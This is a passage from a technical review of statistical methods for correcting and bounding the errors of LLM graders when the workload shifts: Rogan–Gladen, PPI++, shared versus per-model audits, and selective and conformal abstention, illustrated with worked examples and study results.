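| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.091 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| PPI | ±0.061 |
| PPI++ | ±0.055 |

A random labelled sample and the workload have the same true accuracy, so any difference between their pass rates is due to chance. PPI++ makes a modest adjustment for this difference, while the Rogan–Gladen formula treats it as a real change in accuracy and magnifies it.

For a very large workload, the comparison depends only on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. PPI++ saves a fraction ρ² of the labels, so it helps whenever ρ² is above zero. For Rogan–Gladen,

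variance = (1/ρ² − 1) × variance with human labels alone

Rogan–Gladen therefore beats human labels only when ρ² is above one half. By Dorner and colleagues' limit, ρ² can't exceed one half if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, so Rogan–Gladen with fresh labels is never worthwhile for such a grader.

With weak graders, even PPI++ gains little. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge whether people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The graders' estimated J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals averaged 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a win rate. PPI++'s averaged 0.27 to 0.30, but the textbook formula for that many human labels alone gives widths of 0.23 to 0.26, so the graders apparently added nothing.

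The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues assume no shift and leave shifts to future work, while Lee and colleagues want a method that still works when the base rate has changed. Rogan–Gladen is therefore mainly useful when the old audit is all the team has. Even then, it is worth checking how many fresh labels would give the same precision. The example's 200-label audit gives a margin of ±0.11, which about 74 fresh labels would match without any grader.

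### What has to stay the same

Every correction here that uses an old audit assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the workload as in the audit. If they have changed, the corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw pass rate, and its confidence interval won't show this. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable estimates of these two rates may be the biggest barrier to using the method in epidemiology.

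Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check that needs no new labels. If only the share of correct outputs has changed, the audited outputs should resemble the workload after the team reweights them to match the corrected score. Suppose the correct outputs in the audit average 200 words and the incorrect ones 300. If the corrected score is 50%, the workload's outputs should average 250 words. If they average 400, something else has changed too, and the team needs fresh labels to find out whether it affects the grader. A match is weaker evidence that nothing else has changed, because a new model's mistakes could be the same length as the old ones but much harder to catch.

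## When the error rates themselves change, and what it does to comparisons

Landesberg and Narayan varied only the share of correct outputs in an experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and the Rogan–Gladen correction's average bias stayed below 0.007. A change in the grader's sensitivity or specificity can cause much larger errors, especially when a team compares two models but has audited the grader on only one of them.

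### The error in the corrected score

Suppose the audit found a sensitivity of q1 and a specificity of q0, but the rates on the workload are really q1′ and q0′. The workload's pass rate is then

p′ = θ·q1′ + (1 − θ)(1 − q0′)

If the old rates still held, the pass rate would be p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0), and the correction would turn it into exactly θ. Because the correction divides by J, the corrected score is off by (p′ − p) / J, which is

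error = [ θ(q1′ − q1) − (1 − θ)(q0′ − q0) ] / J

Here J is the value from the audit, because that is what the team divides by. This error adds to sampling error, and neither a larger workload nor more labels on the old outputs will reduce it.

For example, suppose true accuracy is 0.6 and specificity has fallen by 0.2, while sensitivity hasn't changed. The top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for any grader, but the final error depends heavily on J:

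| | Audited at 0.95 on both rates | Audited at 0.65 on both rates |
|---|---|---|
| J in the audit | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pass rate on the workload | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Corrected score | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The weaker grader's pass rate happens to be almost right, and correcting it adds 26 points of error.

Changes in sensitivity and specificity can add up or cancel out. If a grader becomes more lenient, its sensitivity rises and its specificity falls, and both changes raise the corrected score. If sensitivity also rose by 0.05, the two scores in the table would be 0.72 and 0.97. If the grader instead becomes less accurate on both correct and incorrect outputs, the drop in sensitivity lowers the corrected score and the drop in specificity raises it. At a true accuracy of 0.6, a fall of 0.13 in sensitivity would cancel the fall of 0.2 in specificity, and the corrected score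 would be right even though the grader had become much worse. The same two changes wouldn't cancel on a workload with a different true accuracy.

### Comparing two models with one audit

Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time. A team audits the grader on A's outputs and finds a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. B's mistakes are more plausible, so on B's outputs the grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.5. The grader passes 66% of A's outputs and 74% of B's. If the team uses A's error rates to correct both pass rates, it gets 60% for A and 73% for B, so B looks 13 points better even though the two models are equally accurate.

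The confidence interval doesn't account for a difference in the grader's error rates between the two models. With 10,000 outputs from each model and an audit of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs from A, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 17 points. Using the same audit for both models even makes the interval narrower, because much of the sampling error in the audited rates affects both scores alike and cancels out of the difference, leaving only the error in J.

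The uncorrected gap in this example is only 8 points. Whenever two models are equally good, correcting both with a shared audit divides any false gap between them by J, which makes it larger. The correction is more useful when the models are far apart and the grader's error rates are nearly the same for both, because the raw pass rates then understate a large gap and the correction restores most of it. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives the general form of this trade-off for successive versions of an AI agent. The correction is most likely to worsen close comparisons, which are also where teams most want a precise answer.

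Even an accurate grader can get the direction of a small difference wrong. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, gives the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. A product change raises the share of good outputs by 2 points, to 65%, but the grader is 3 points less sensitive on the new version's outputs. As a result, the pass rate falls by 0.25 points. Grading more outputs would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. If the team knew only that neither error rate differed by more than 3 points between the versions, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

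### Simulations with shared and separate audits

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. One set of simulations varied the grader's J on the first model and kept it 0.05 higher on the second. The other set fixed J at 0.3 on the first model and set it as much as 0.3 higher on the second.

The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared audit did steadily worse as J fell. Even when the two models' J differed by only 0.05, its 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely at moderate J. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw pass rates. Auditing each model separately removed much of this bias, but the Rogan–Gladen estimates became very noisy at low J. PPI++ with a separate audit for each model kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

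These simulations set sensitivity equal to specificity, so both rates improve together from one model to the next and their effects partly cancel. A real grader that is more lenient towards one model could distort the comparison more.

### Four subjects with an answer key

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. Each grader saw a model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. A random third of the questions were the audit sample, and the rest were the workload.

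The shared audit used only Qwen's outputs, as if Qwen were a team's current model and Gemma 3 a new rival with no labels. The PPI++ results below use the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The figures are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's:

| Subject | Grader | True difference | Raw pass rates | Rogan–Gladen, shared audit | Rogan–Gladen, audit per model | PPI++, audit per model |
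|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
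| Engineering | Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

In all eight rows, the shared correction is further from the truth than the raw pass rates. Its average error is 15 points, compared with 7 for the raw rates and 4 for PPI++. The raw rates are nearly perfect in two rows, but only because the grader misjudges both models by about the same amount.

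Biology was the worst case. Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind Qwen, with 95% intervals of −0.493 to −0.194 for one grader and −0.341 to −0.117 for the other. The problem was clearly visible in the audit data, where J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's outputs, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's, and the intervals for the difference in J excluded zero.

Most of the gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen is in the graders' sensitivity, though Fiedler points to their low specificity on Gemma 3. The graders passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct outputs and 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Qwen's sensitivity was therefore the wrong number to use for Gemma 3, even if the graders were right to fail some of the outputs the answer key marked correct. A model can reach the right letter through poor reasoning, and the key would still count it as correct.

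In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and J looked acceptable. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.40 on Gemma 3 and 0.52 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the two values were even closer. Yet Gemma 3 came out worse under the shared correction, with intervals that excluded zero for both graders. For Mistral Large, the formula above gives a resulting error of about −0.054 in Gemma 3's score, which is most of the error Fiedler observed.

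The difference in J is an incomplete check because it adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, while the error formula weights them by θ and 1 − θ respectively and subtracts one from the other. Here, about 74% of outputs are correct, so a change in sensitivity matters nearly three times as much as the same change in specificity. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.06 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and the interval for that difference did exclude zero.

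Engineering has the opposite problem: the changes offset each other in J but add up in the score. Mistral Large was more lenient towards Gemma 3 than towards Qwen, with specificity 0.16 lower and sensitivity 0.055 higher. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a gap of 1 point into one of 21. A team that looked at specificity alone would have seen the problem.

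The law results show that a low J can make a comparison inconclusive even without a clear difference between the models. Mistral Large's J was below 0.2 for both models. The interval ran from −0.071 to +0.374 with the shared correction and from −0.457 to +0.245 with separate audits.

### Why PPI++ did better, and where it missed

PPI++ does better with an audit for each model because it starts from human labels on that model's outputs, so the grader's error rates can differ between models. As J falls, PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts less weight, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction gives them more.

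This advantage disappears if the models share an audit. PPI++ would then have to estimate B's accuracy from A's labels and, as with an old audit, its weight λ would have to be 1/J to avoid bias. Fiedler shows that this weight gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Switching estimators doesn't avoid the problem, because any method that estimates the gap from pass rates and a shared audit has to divide by J.

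PPI++ was still wrong in biology, where it ranked the models correctly but put the difference at about 0.14 instead of 0.048. Fiedler ran it with two label budgets and two graders, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. A likely reason is an unlucky sample. With J near zero for Gemma 3, PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled third of the questions, and the widths of the published intervals imply that Gemma 3 got about 81% of those right and Qwen 68%. On the remaining questions, the figures were 77% and 72%. The two graders also gave almost the same PPI++ estimates, as they would if the estimates depended mostly on the labels. With only one split per subject, the study can't show how often this would happen.

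### Successive versions of an agent

The models in that study were small and fairly old, but the same problem occurs with recent graders. Li tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents write patches for real software issues. Li's study covers 35 public submissions that ran different models through the same simple agent program, and 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three graders (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each issue and patch but didn't see the tests, which supplied the true labels.

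The raw difference between two versions was off by 3.8 points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates from the old one, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. The graders' typical J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction also magnified ordinary sampling error. But sampling error can't explain the whole increase, because the correction multiplied the error by 5.2 here and by only about 1.7 in simulations where the graders' error rates were the same for every agent. A fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding before it finished. On the 87% of patches that all four graders marked, its error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

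The graders' errors mostly favoured stronger agents. On the same issues, they passed patches that had failed the tests 21 to 26 percentage points more often when the patches came from the better half of the agents. A follow-up with eight configurations of a different agent program, OpenHands, showed the same pattern. Some of these patches may have been correct, since GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23% of a sample of failed patches that most graders had passed. But it didn't disagree more often for stronger agents, so errors in the tests probably don't explain the pattern.

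A shift in a grader's error rates can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. For one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a 0.4-point drop in success rate. GPT-5 mini's grades showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6, both with intervals above zero. Across the 60 comparisons, the graders' results alone showed eight improvements that the tests couldn't confirm.

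Li also found a clear reversal in τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. On retail tasks, the benchmark's own scoring put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol put it 18 points ahead. The policy tells agents not to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude constantly broke this rule, which the benchmark's scoring doesn't penalize. When GPT-6 Sol rejected Claude's successful conversations, it cited the rule nearly a third of the time, but it never did so when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. An audit of GPT-4o alone would have missed the problem. GPT-6 Sol may have been right to enforce the rule, so a team has to decide what counts as success before it can measure the grader's errors.

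### What an audit of each model costs

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to share one audit across several models. Landesberg and Narayan put the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of a grader's score. Their trusted labels came from GPT-5, which is presumably cheaper than a human expert. A team comparing ten models with 200 labels each needs 2,000 labels, or 200 if it shares one audit.

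It is fairer to compare the two methods using the same total number of labels. In the MMLU-Pro study, PPI++ with the labels split between the two models was closer to the truth than the shared correction in seven of the eight rows. A team that can collect only 200 labels for two models will therefore usually do better to label 100 outputs from each.

Small separate audits are still imprecise, especially with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared how often models made unsupported claims about invented people, places and films after different follow-up prompts. The automatic grader's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 over all the prompts, but the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 1 of 38 after one prompt to 7 of 21 after another. With samples this small, the differences between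 prompts could be due to chance.

Crayton then used 48 audited responses per prompt to correct one comparison, which changed the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2. The interval, −14.6 to +19.7, is too wide to be useful. Labelling 300 matched responses under each prompt gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 11.8. These labels came from another LLM, so the example is better evidence of the two methods' precision than of the true difference.

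Labelling both models' answers to the same questions helps. If two models are each right 70% of the time and exactly one of them is right on 25% of questions, pairing gives the same precision with about 40% fewer labelled questions than two separate samples. The grader may add little to a close comparison. With 80 SWE-bench issues labelled for both versions, Li got intervals 14.9 points wide from the labels alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++.

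A shared audit is easiest to defend when the claimed difference is large and J is high. If neither error rate differs by more than d between the models, the shared audit adds an error of at most d/J to the comparison. When d is 0.05, that limit is under 6 points for a grader with a J of 0.9 and about 17 points for one with a J of 0.3. Allowing for sampling error, the first grader could support a claim that one model is 20 points better than another, but not a claim that it is 3 points better.

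Measuring d is difficult because it requires labels for outputs from both models. Fiedler accepts that this uses up part of the saving, and suggests that a team can reuse an audit in later evaluations once it has shown that the grader's error rates are stable across a set of models. This is reasonable for models already in the set, but it doesn't cover a newly released model, which is usually the one the team wants to evaluate.

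### What a comparison should report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reports that rely on a grader. For a comparison between models, the most important items are:

- **The estimator.** Say whether the scores are raw or corrected, and name the method.
- **The audit.** Say which models' outputs people labelled, and how many. If the models share an audit, give evidence that the grader treats them alike.
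- **The grader's accuracy on each model.** Give sensitivity, specificity and J for each, with intervals.
- **The difference in J between the models, with its interval.** An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing an audit, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe. The engineering and mathematics results are good reasons to give the differences in sensitivity and specificity as well.
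- **The estimated difference between the models, with its interval.** The interval should reflect sampling error in both the audit and the workload. If the models answered the same questions, the calculation should keep their answers paired.

If J is low for either model or clearly differs between them, the report should make a weaker claim. Trying several estimators and publishing the most favourable result would be worse than using no correction. In the biology comparison, a fair report would have said that the graders were too inaccurate on Gemma 3's outputs to show which model was better.

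## Letting the grader abstain when the workload has changed

A team may be able to trust some of a grader's verdicts even if it can't trust them all. In selective grading, the team accepts a verdict only if the grader's uncertainty is below a threshold, and sends the other outputs to people. It sets the threshold on the audit sample so that, for example, at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong. Like an error rate, the threshold can go out of date when the workload changes. A grader ought to be less certain about unfamiliar material, which would send more of it to people, but graders can also be confidently wrong.

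### How SCOPE sets the threshold

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a method for graders that pick the better of two answers. The grader judges each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities the grader gives to the same answer. If the grader prefers answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, the average is 0.7. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average, which is 0.61 here. The score is 0.20 for an average of 0.95 and 0.69 (the maximum) for an average of 0.5.

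For a 10% target, SCOPE looks for the highest threshold at which the audited verdicts satisfy

wrong accepted verdicts − 0.1 × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

Without the −1, this would just say that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts in the audit are wrong. The −1 is a margin for the next, unaudited verdict. Here is an invented audit of 200 verdicts:

| Highest uncertainty accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Wrong − 0.1 × accepted |
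|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 8 | −1 |
| 0.4 | 110 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 13 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 170 | 22 | +5 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 40 | +20 |

SCOPE would choose 0.5, even though 0.4 fails, and would accept about 70% of later verdicts. If no threshold works, it abstains on everything.

The proof relies on exchangeability to extend the result from the audit to a new verdict. If the new verdict could equally well have been any of the audited ones, its expected contribution to the total equals the average over all 201 verdicts. The audited verdicts add up to −1 or less and the new one adds at most 0.9, so the average is below zero and the expected error rate is under 10%. If the workload has changed, the new verdict isn't interchangeable with the audited ones and the argument fails.

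The argument has a gap even when the workload hasn't changed. The audited verdicts helped to choose the threshold and the new one didn't, so the audited ones will tend to look slightly more accurate. Suppose the uncertainty scores were random numbers and the grader was wrong 15% of the time. The ten audited verdicts with the lowest scores would have a 20% chance of all being right. If they were, SCOPE would accept some verdicts, and 15% of those it accepted later would be wrong. The 10% limit therefore also depends on the scores separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

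In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, the scores were good enough for abstention to reduce errors. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from each of three benchmarks, using half of each set to choose the threshold. The graders were wrong 12% to 27% of the time without abstention, while the average error among accepted verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9%. The graders accepted 59% to 98% of verdicts on RewardBench, but only 25% to 55% on MT-Bench, a set of harder multi-turn conversations. On JudgeBench, the two smaller models accepted 2% and 11%.

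Random mistakes in the audit labels make the grader abstain more. Flipping 10% of the audit labels at random cut one grader's share of accepted verdicts on MT-Bench from 51% to 14%. Mistakes that people and the grader share would probably make it abstain less.

### Using the threshold on another benchmark

Badshah and colleagues also set the threshold on one benchmark and used it on another. Each cell gives the percentage of accepted verdicts that were wrong, with the percentage accepted in brackets. The target error rate was 10%.

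| Grader | Threshold set on | Used on MT-Bench | Used on RewardBench | Used on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 9.8 (24.8) | 4.9 (35.0) | 7.9 (29.2) |
| | RewardBench | 15.7 (59.6) | 9.8 (59.0) | 14.9 (63.1) |
| | Chatbot Arena | 12.2 (39.5) | 6.7 (44.2) | 10.0 (43.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 9.8 (50.6) | 3.9 (58.5) | 9.1 (44.6) |
| | RewardBench | 18.3 (87.6) | 9.9 (89.1) | 18.7 (88.4) |
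| | Chatbot Arena | 10.3 (52.1) | 4.3 (59.8) | 9.8 (46.6) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 10.0 (50.6) | 3.5 (67.4) | 9.0 (50.5) |
| | RewardBench | 19.3 (98.0) | 9.8 (98.2) | 20.3 (97.7) |
| | Chatbot Arena | 10.7 (56.2) | 3.8 (71.3) | 9.9 (55.2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 9.9 (54.8) | 5.3 (61.8) | 9.9 (58.2) |
| | RewardBench | 18.9 (91.7) | 9.8 (93.3) | 17.1 (92.5) |
| | Chatbot Arena | 9.9 (55.0) | 5.3 (61.8) | 10.0 (58.4) |

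RewardBench is the easiest of the three benchmarks. When thresholds set there were used on the other two, 15% to 20% of accepted verdicts were wrong. With thresholds from the harder benchmarks, only 3.5% to 6.7% of accepted verdicts on RewardBench were wrong, but the thresholds were so strict that people would have had to label many outputs unnecessarily. Thresholds from MT-Bench held on Chatbot Arena, but those from Chatbot Arena led to error rates slightly above the target on MT-Bench for three of the four graders, although Badshah and colleagues say that transfer between the two holds.

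With the RewardBench threshold, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate doubled from RewardBench to MT-Bench, but a team monitoring how often it abstained would have seen almost no change. It accepted 98.2% of verdicts on RewardBench and 98.0% on MT-Bench.

### Choosing the threshold more cautiously

One response is to set the threshold on deliberately varied data and require stronger evidence. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as news topics. It uses half of the labelled data to propose thresholds and the other half to test them, from strictest to loosest. A threshold passes if the 90% upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target, and testing stops at the first failure. If no accepted answer is wrong, this test needs 22 accepted answers to pass at a 10% target, whereas SCOPE's rule needs ten.

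The labelled data included two tasks unlike the usual ones, to stand in for future changes. On new tasks, this method exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when the same procedure used the model's highest option probability as its only measure of uncertainty. Giving unfamiliar inputs a stricter threshold made little difference. Some questions looked just like the old data, but the models answered them wrongly with high confidence, while some unfamiliar inputs were easy. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for kinds of shift that the calibration data didn't include.

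### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a grader a way to abstain. The grader returns a set of labels that should contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. In pass-or-fail grading, a set with one label counts as a verdict, and the grader abstains when the set contains both.

Suppose a grader gives each output a probability of being correct, and people have labelled 99 outputs. The method works as follows:

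1. For each labelled output, compute 1 minus the probability that the grader gave to the true label. A high value means that the grader was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new output, compute the same value for each possible label and keep every label whose value is at or below the cutoff.

An output with a 0.8 probability of being correct has values of 0.2 for "correct" and 0.8 for "incorrect", so its set contains only "correct". At a probability of 0.6, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the set contains both labels. If the new output is exchangeable with the audited ones, its true label's value is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

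Under this guarantee, the error rate among actual verdicts can still exceed the target, because a set with both labels always counts as a success. If the target is 10% and 60% of sets contain both labels, all the misses can fall on the other 40%, so up to a quarter of the actual verdicts could be wrong. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, accepting only sets with one option led to an error rate above the 10% target in 9 to 14 of 27 cases.

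Sets can also be too wide to be useful when the workload hasn't changed. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. At the 90% level, its sets contained three of the five ratings on average.

### Reweighting for a changed mix

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts the cutoff when the kinds of item have changed in frequency. Suppose an audit of 1,000 outputs had 800 answers to ordinary questions and 200 pieces of code, and the workload is 40% ordinary answers and 60% code. At the cutoff of 0.7, the sets miss the true label for 40 of the ordinary answers (5%) and 60 of the pieces of code (30%). That is 10% of the audit, but in the workload it would be

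0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

The method therefore weights each audited item by its kind's share of the workload divided by that kind's share of the audit. An ordinary answer gets a weight of 0.5, and a piece of code gets 3. The method then raises the cutoff until the missed items make up no more than 10% of the total weight. If a cutoff of 0.85 misses 10 ordinary answers and 30 pieces of code, their combined weight is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. The sets are valid again, but the grader now abstains whenever its probability is between 0.15 and 0.85.

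The new item also gets a weight, which makes the method abstain on kinds of output that the audit hardly covered. If only 2 of the 1,000 audited outputs were in French but 30% of the workload is, each French output has a weight of 150. A new French output makes up 150 / 1,150, or 13%, of the total weight. This is more than 10%, so its set always contains both labels and the method abstains. SCOPE has no such feature and would accept a confident verdict on a French output.

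All this assumes that the weights are right and that items of the same kind with the same grader score are as likely to be correct as they were before the workload changed.

### When the group shares are uncertain

Weights usually come from counting items in two samples, so they have sampling error. Shihab and Afrin's method, CS-WCP, allows for this error by computing an interval for each group's share of the audit and of the workload. If code makes up 200 of 1,000 audited items and 60 of 100 items from the workload, the 95% intervals are about 18% to 23% and 50% to 70%, so the weight for code could be from 2.2 to 4.0. The method uses somewhat wider intervals than these, because all of them have to hold at once. CS-WCP keeps a label if any combination of weights in the intervals would keep it. If the intervals contain the true shares, its sets are therefore at least as large as those from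 the true weights.

The guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − δ − τ − κ

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true label. The team chooses α, the allowed miss rate, and δ, the chance that some interval is wrong. The penalty τ measures how much the mix of items has changed within the groups. The penalty κ is the average change in the probability that an output is correct, given all the information the method has about that output. If κ is 0.2, a nominal 90% guarantee falls below 70%. Labels from the workload can provide a lower bound on the two penalties combined, and the largest such bound in the experiments was 0.074.

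When Shihab and Afrin changed only the proportions of the groups, CS-WCP reduced the number of transfers with measured coverage below 90% from 44 to 13 out of 336. The average set grew from 1.65 to 1.74 labels. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 92.5% coverage target did almost as well, with 16 transfers below 90% and the same average set size.

The harder test was the 336 transfers from one subject area to another:

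| Method | Coverage | Average labels per set | Transfers below 90% | Single-label verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, set to 90% | 0.882 | 1.61 | 128 | 30% |
| Ordinary conformal, set to 98% | 0.971 | 1.88 | 31 | 24% |
| Weighted by estimated group shares, 90% | 0.951 | 1.84 | 59 | 31% |
| Weighted by estimated group shares, 92.5% | 0.970 | 1.89 | 38 | 27% |
| CS-WCP, 90% | 0.962 | 1.87 | 48 | 29% |
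| Weighted and tuned with 60 new labels | 0.984 | 1.92 | 11 | 20% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the first two. It counts every miss as a wrong verdict, which assumes that almost no sets were empty. This was true when only the proportions changed.

CS-WCP raised coverage from 0.882 to 0.962 by abstaining more often. Its average prediction set contained 1.87 of the 2 possible labels, so it gave a verdict on only about 13% of outputs. Roughly 29% of those verdicts were wrong, about the same as the 30% for ordinary conformal prediction.

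Simply weighting by the estimated shares, at a slightly stricter level, did about as well as CS-WCP, and so did ordinary conformal prediction at 98%, which ignores the change in the mix. But a team couldn't have known in advance to choose 98%, whereas there is a reason for CS-WCP's degree of caution. The graders were small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably decide more cases. Each transfer also had only 140 test items, so some of the shortfalls are due to chance.

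### Reweighting on features that explain errors

CS-WCP sorts outputs into a few groups by their text. A finer method would weight each output by how typical its full text is of the workload. This tends to fail for long texts because the old and new outputs hardly overlap, as in Afrin and Shihab's transfers of recalibration maps. Most of the differences between the old and new outputs, such as topic, may not affect whether the grader is right.

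*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, proposes a method called RoWCI to deal with this. It reduces each output to a few features that explain grading errors and reweights on those features alone. The researchers report that its coverage was closer to the target than that of the other methods they tried, across changes in model, response style and topic.

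*Range-GRPO*, the training method that updates its calibration at every step, uses a version of RoWCI. Lee and colleagues have an LLM reduce each output to five features, then fit a small model that predicts the true score from them. A classifier learns to tell audited outputs from current ones from these features alone, and its odds that an output is current become the weights. If there are equal numbers of audited and current outputs, a combination of features that the classifier gives a 75% probability of being current gets a weight of 3. In the task where a model picks one word out of ten, the resulting intervals were about 0.36 wide on average on a scale from 0 to 1. That may be good enough for a training signal, but it is too wide to determine most individual scores.

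Using fewer features increases the overlap between the audit and the workload and makes the weights steadier, but it is then less plausible that outputs with the same features are equally likely to be correct in both.

### What no label-free method can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that this problem has no general solution. If a method guarantees that its sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, however the relation between outputs and labels may have changed, its sets must contain an average of at least 1.8 of the two labels. This holds even if the method uses the labelled audit and any amount of unlabelled workload.

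The proof compares two workloads with the same outputs and grader scores. Every output is correct in the first workload and incorrect in the second. Without labels, the method has to return the same sets for both. At least 90% of those sets must include "correct" to meet the guarantee in the first workload, and at least 90% must include "incorrect" to meet it in the second, so the sets contain at least 1.8 labels on average.

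A method that ignored the grader could do just as well by returning both labels 80% of the time and otherwise picking one at random. Each label would then appear in 90% of the sets, and the average size would be 1.8. A guarantee against every possible change therefore makes no use of the grader.

The same two workloads lead to an even stricter conclusion for selective grading. If every output is incorrect, all accepted passes are errors, so passes can make up at most 10% of accepted verdicts. If every output is correct, the same limit applies to fails. Every accepted verdict is either a pass or a fail, so the only way to meet the 10% limit in both cases is to accept nothing.

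These workloads are extreme, and a single fresh label would distinguish them. More realistic changes are harder to detect. In both cases, every label-free safeguard relies on some relation between outputs and correctness that hasn't changed, and unlabelled data can't confirm that it hasn't.

A grader can also easily meet a limit on errors by abstaining on nearly everything, so a team may want to guarantee a minimum share of accepted verdicts too. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data this takes for question-answering systems. A team needs labelled data to confirm the error rate and unlabelled data from the workload to confirm the share of questions answered. The amount of data needed rises steeply as the guaranteed share approaches the most a system can answer within the error limit. If that maximum is 60% of questions, certifying 55% would take more than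 four times as much data as certifying 50%.

Liu and colleagues assume that only the mix of questions has changed, not how likely the system is to be right on a given question. They prove that even under this assumption, no amount of data is enough in general if the weights are unknown. Their method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. No certification was false in either case. On a real shift from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news, the method certified nothing.

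### Abstaining or auditing again

Abstention creates continuing work, because people must label every output the grader doesn't decide. A new audit only has to be done once each time the workload changes. Badshah and colleagues found that a threshold set with 200 labels accepted nearly as many verdicts as one set with 1,000.

Suppose a team uses Qwen2.5-32B with the MT-Bench threshold on 10,000 comparisons like those in RewardBench. The grader accepts 67% of them, so people have to label about 3,260. If the team instead labels 200 comparisons from the new workload and resets the threshold, the grader accepts 96%, and people label about 440 of the next 10,000. After about 700 comparisons, the new threshold has saved as many labels as the 200 used to set it.

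In the opposite direction, the new audit requires more labour but prevents errors. With the RewardBench threshold on comparisons like those in MT-Bench, the same grader accepts 9,800 of 10,000 verdicts, and about 1,900 of them are wrong. If the team resets the threshold using 200 labels, the grader accepts about 4,900, of which about 460 are wrong. People have to label the other 5,100. If that is more than the team can label, this grader isn't accurate enough for the job at a 10% error limit.

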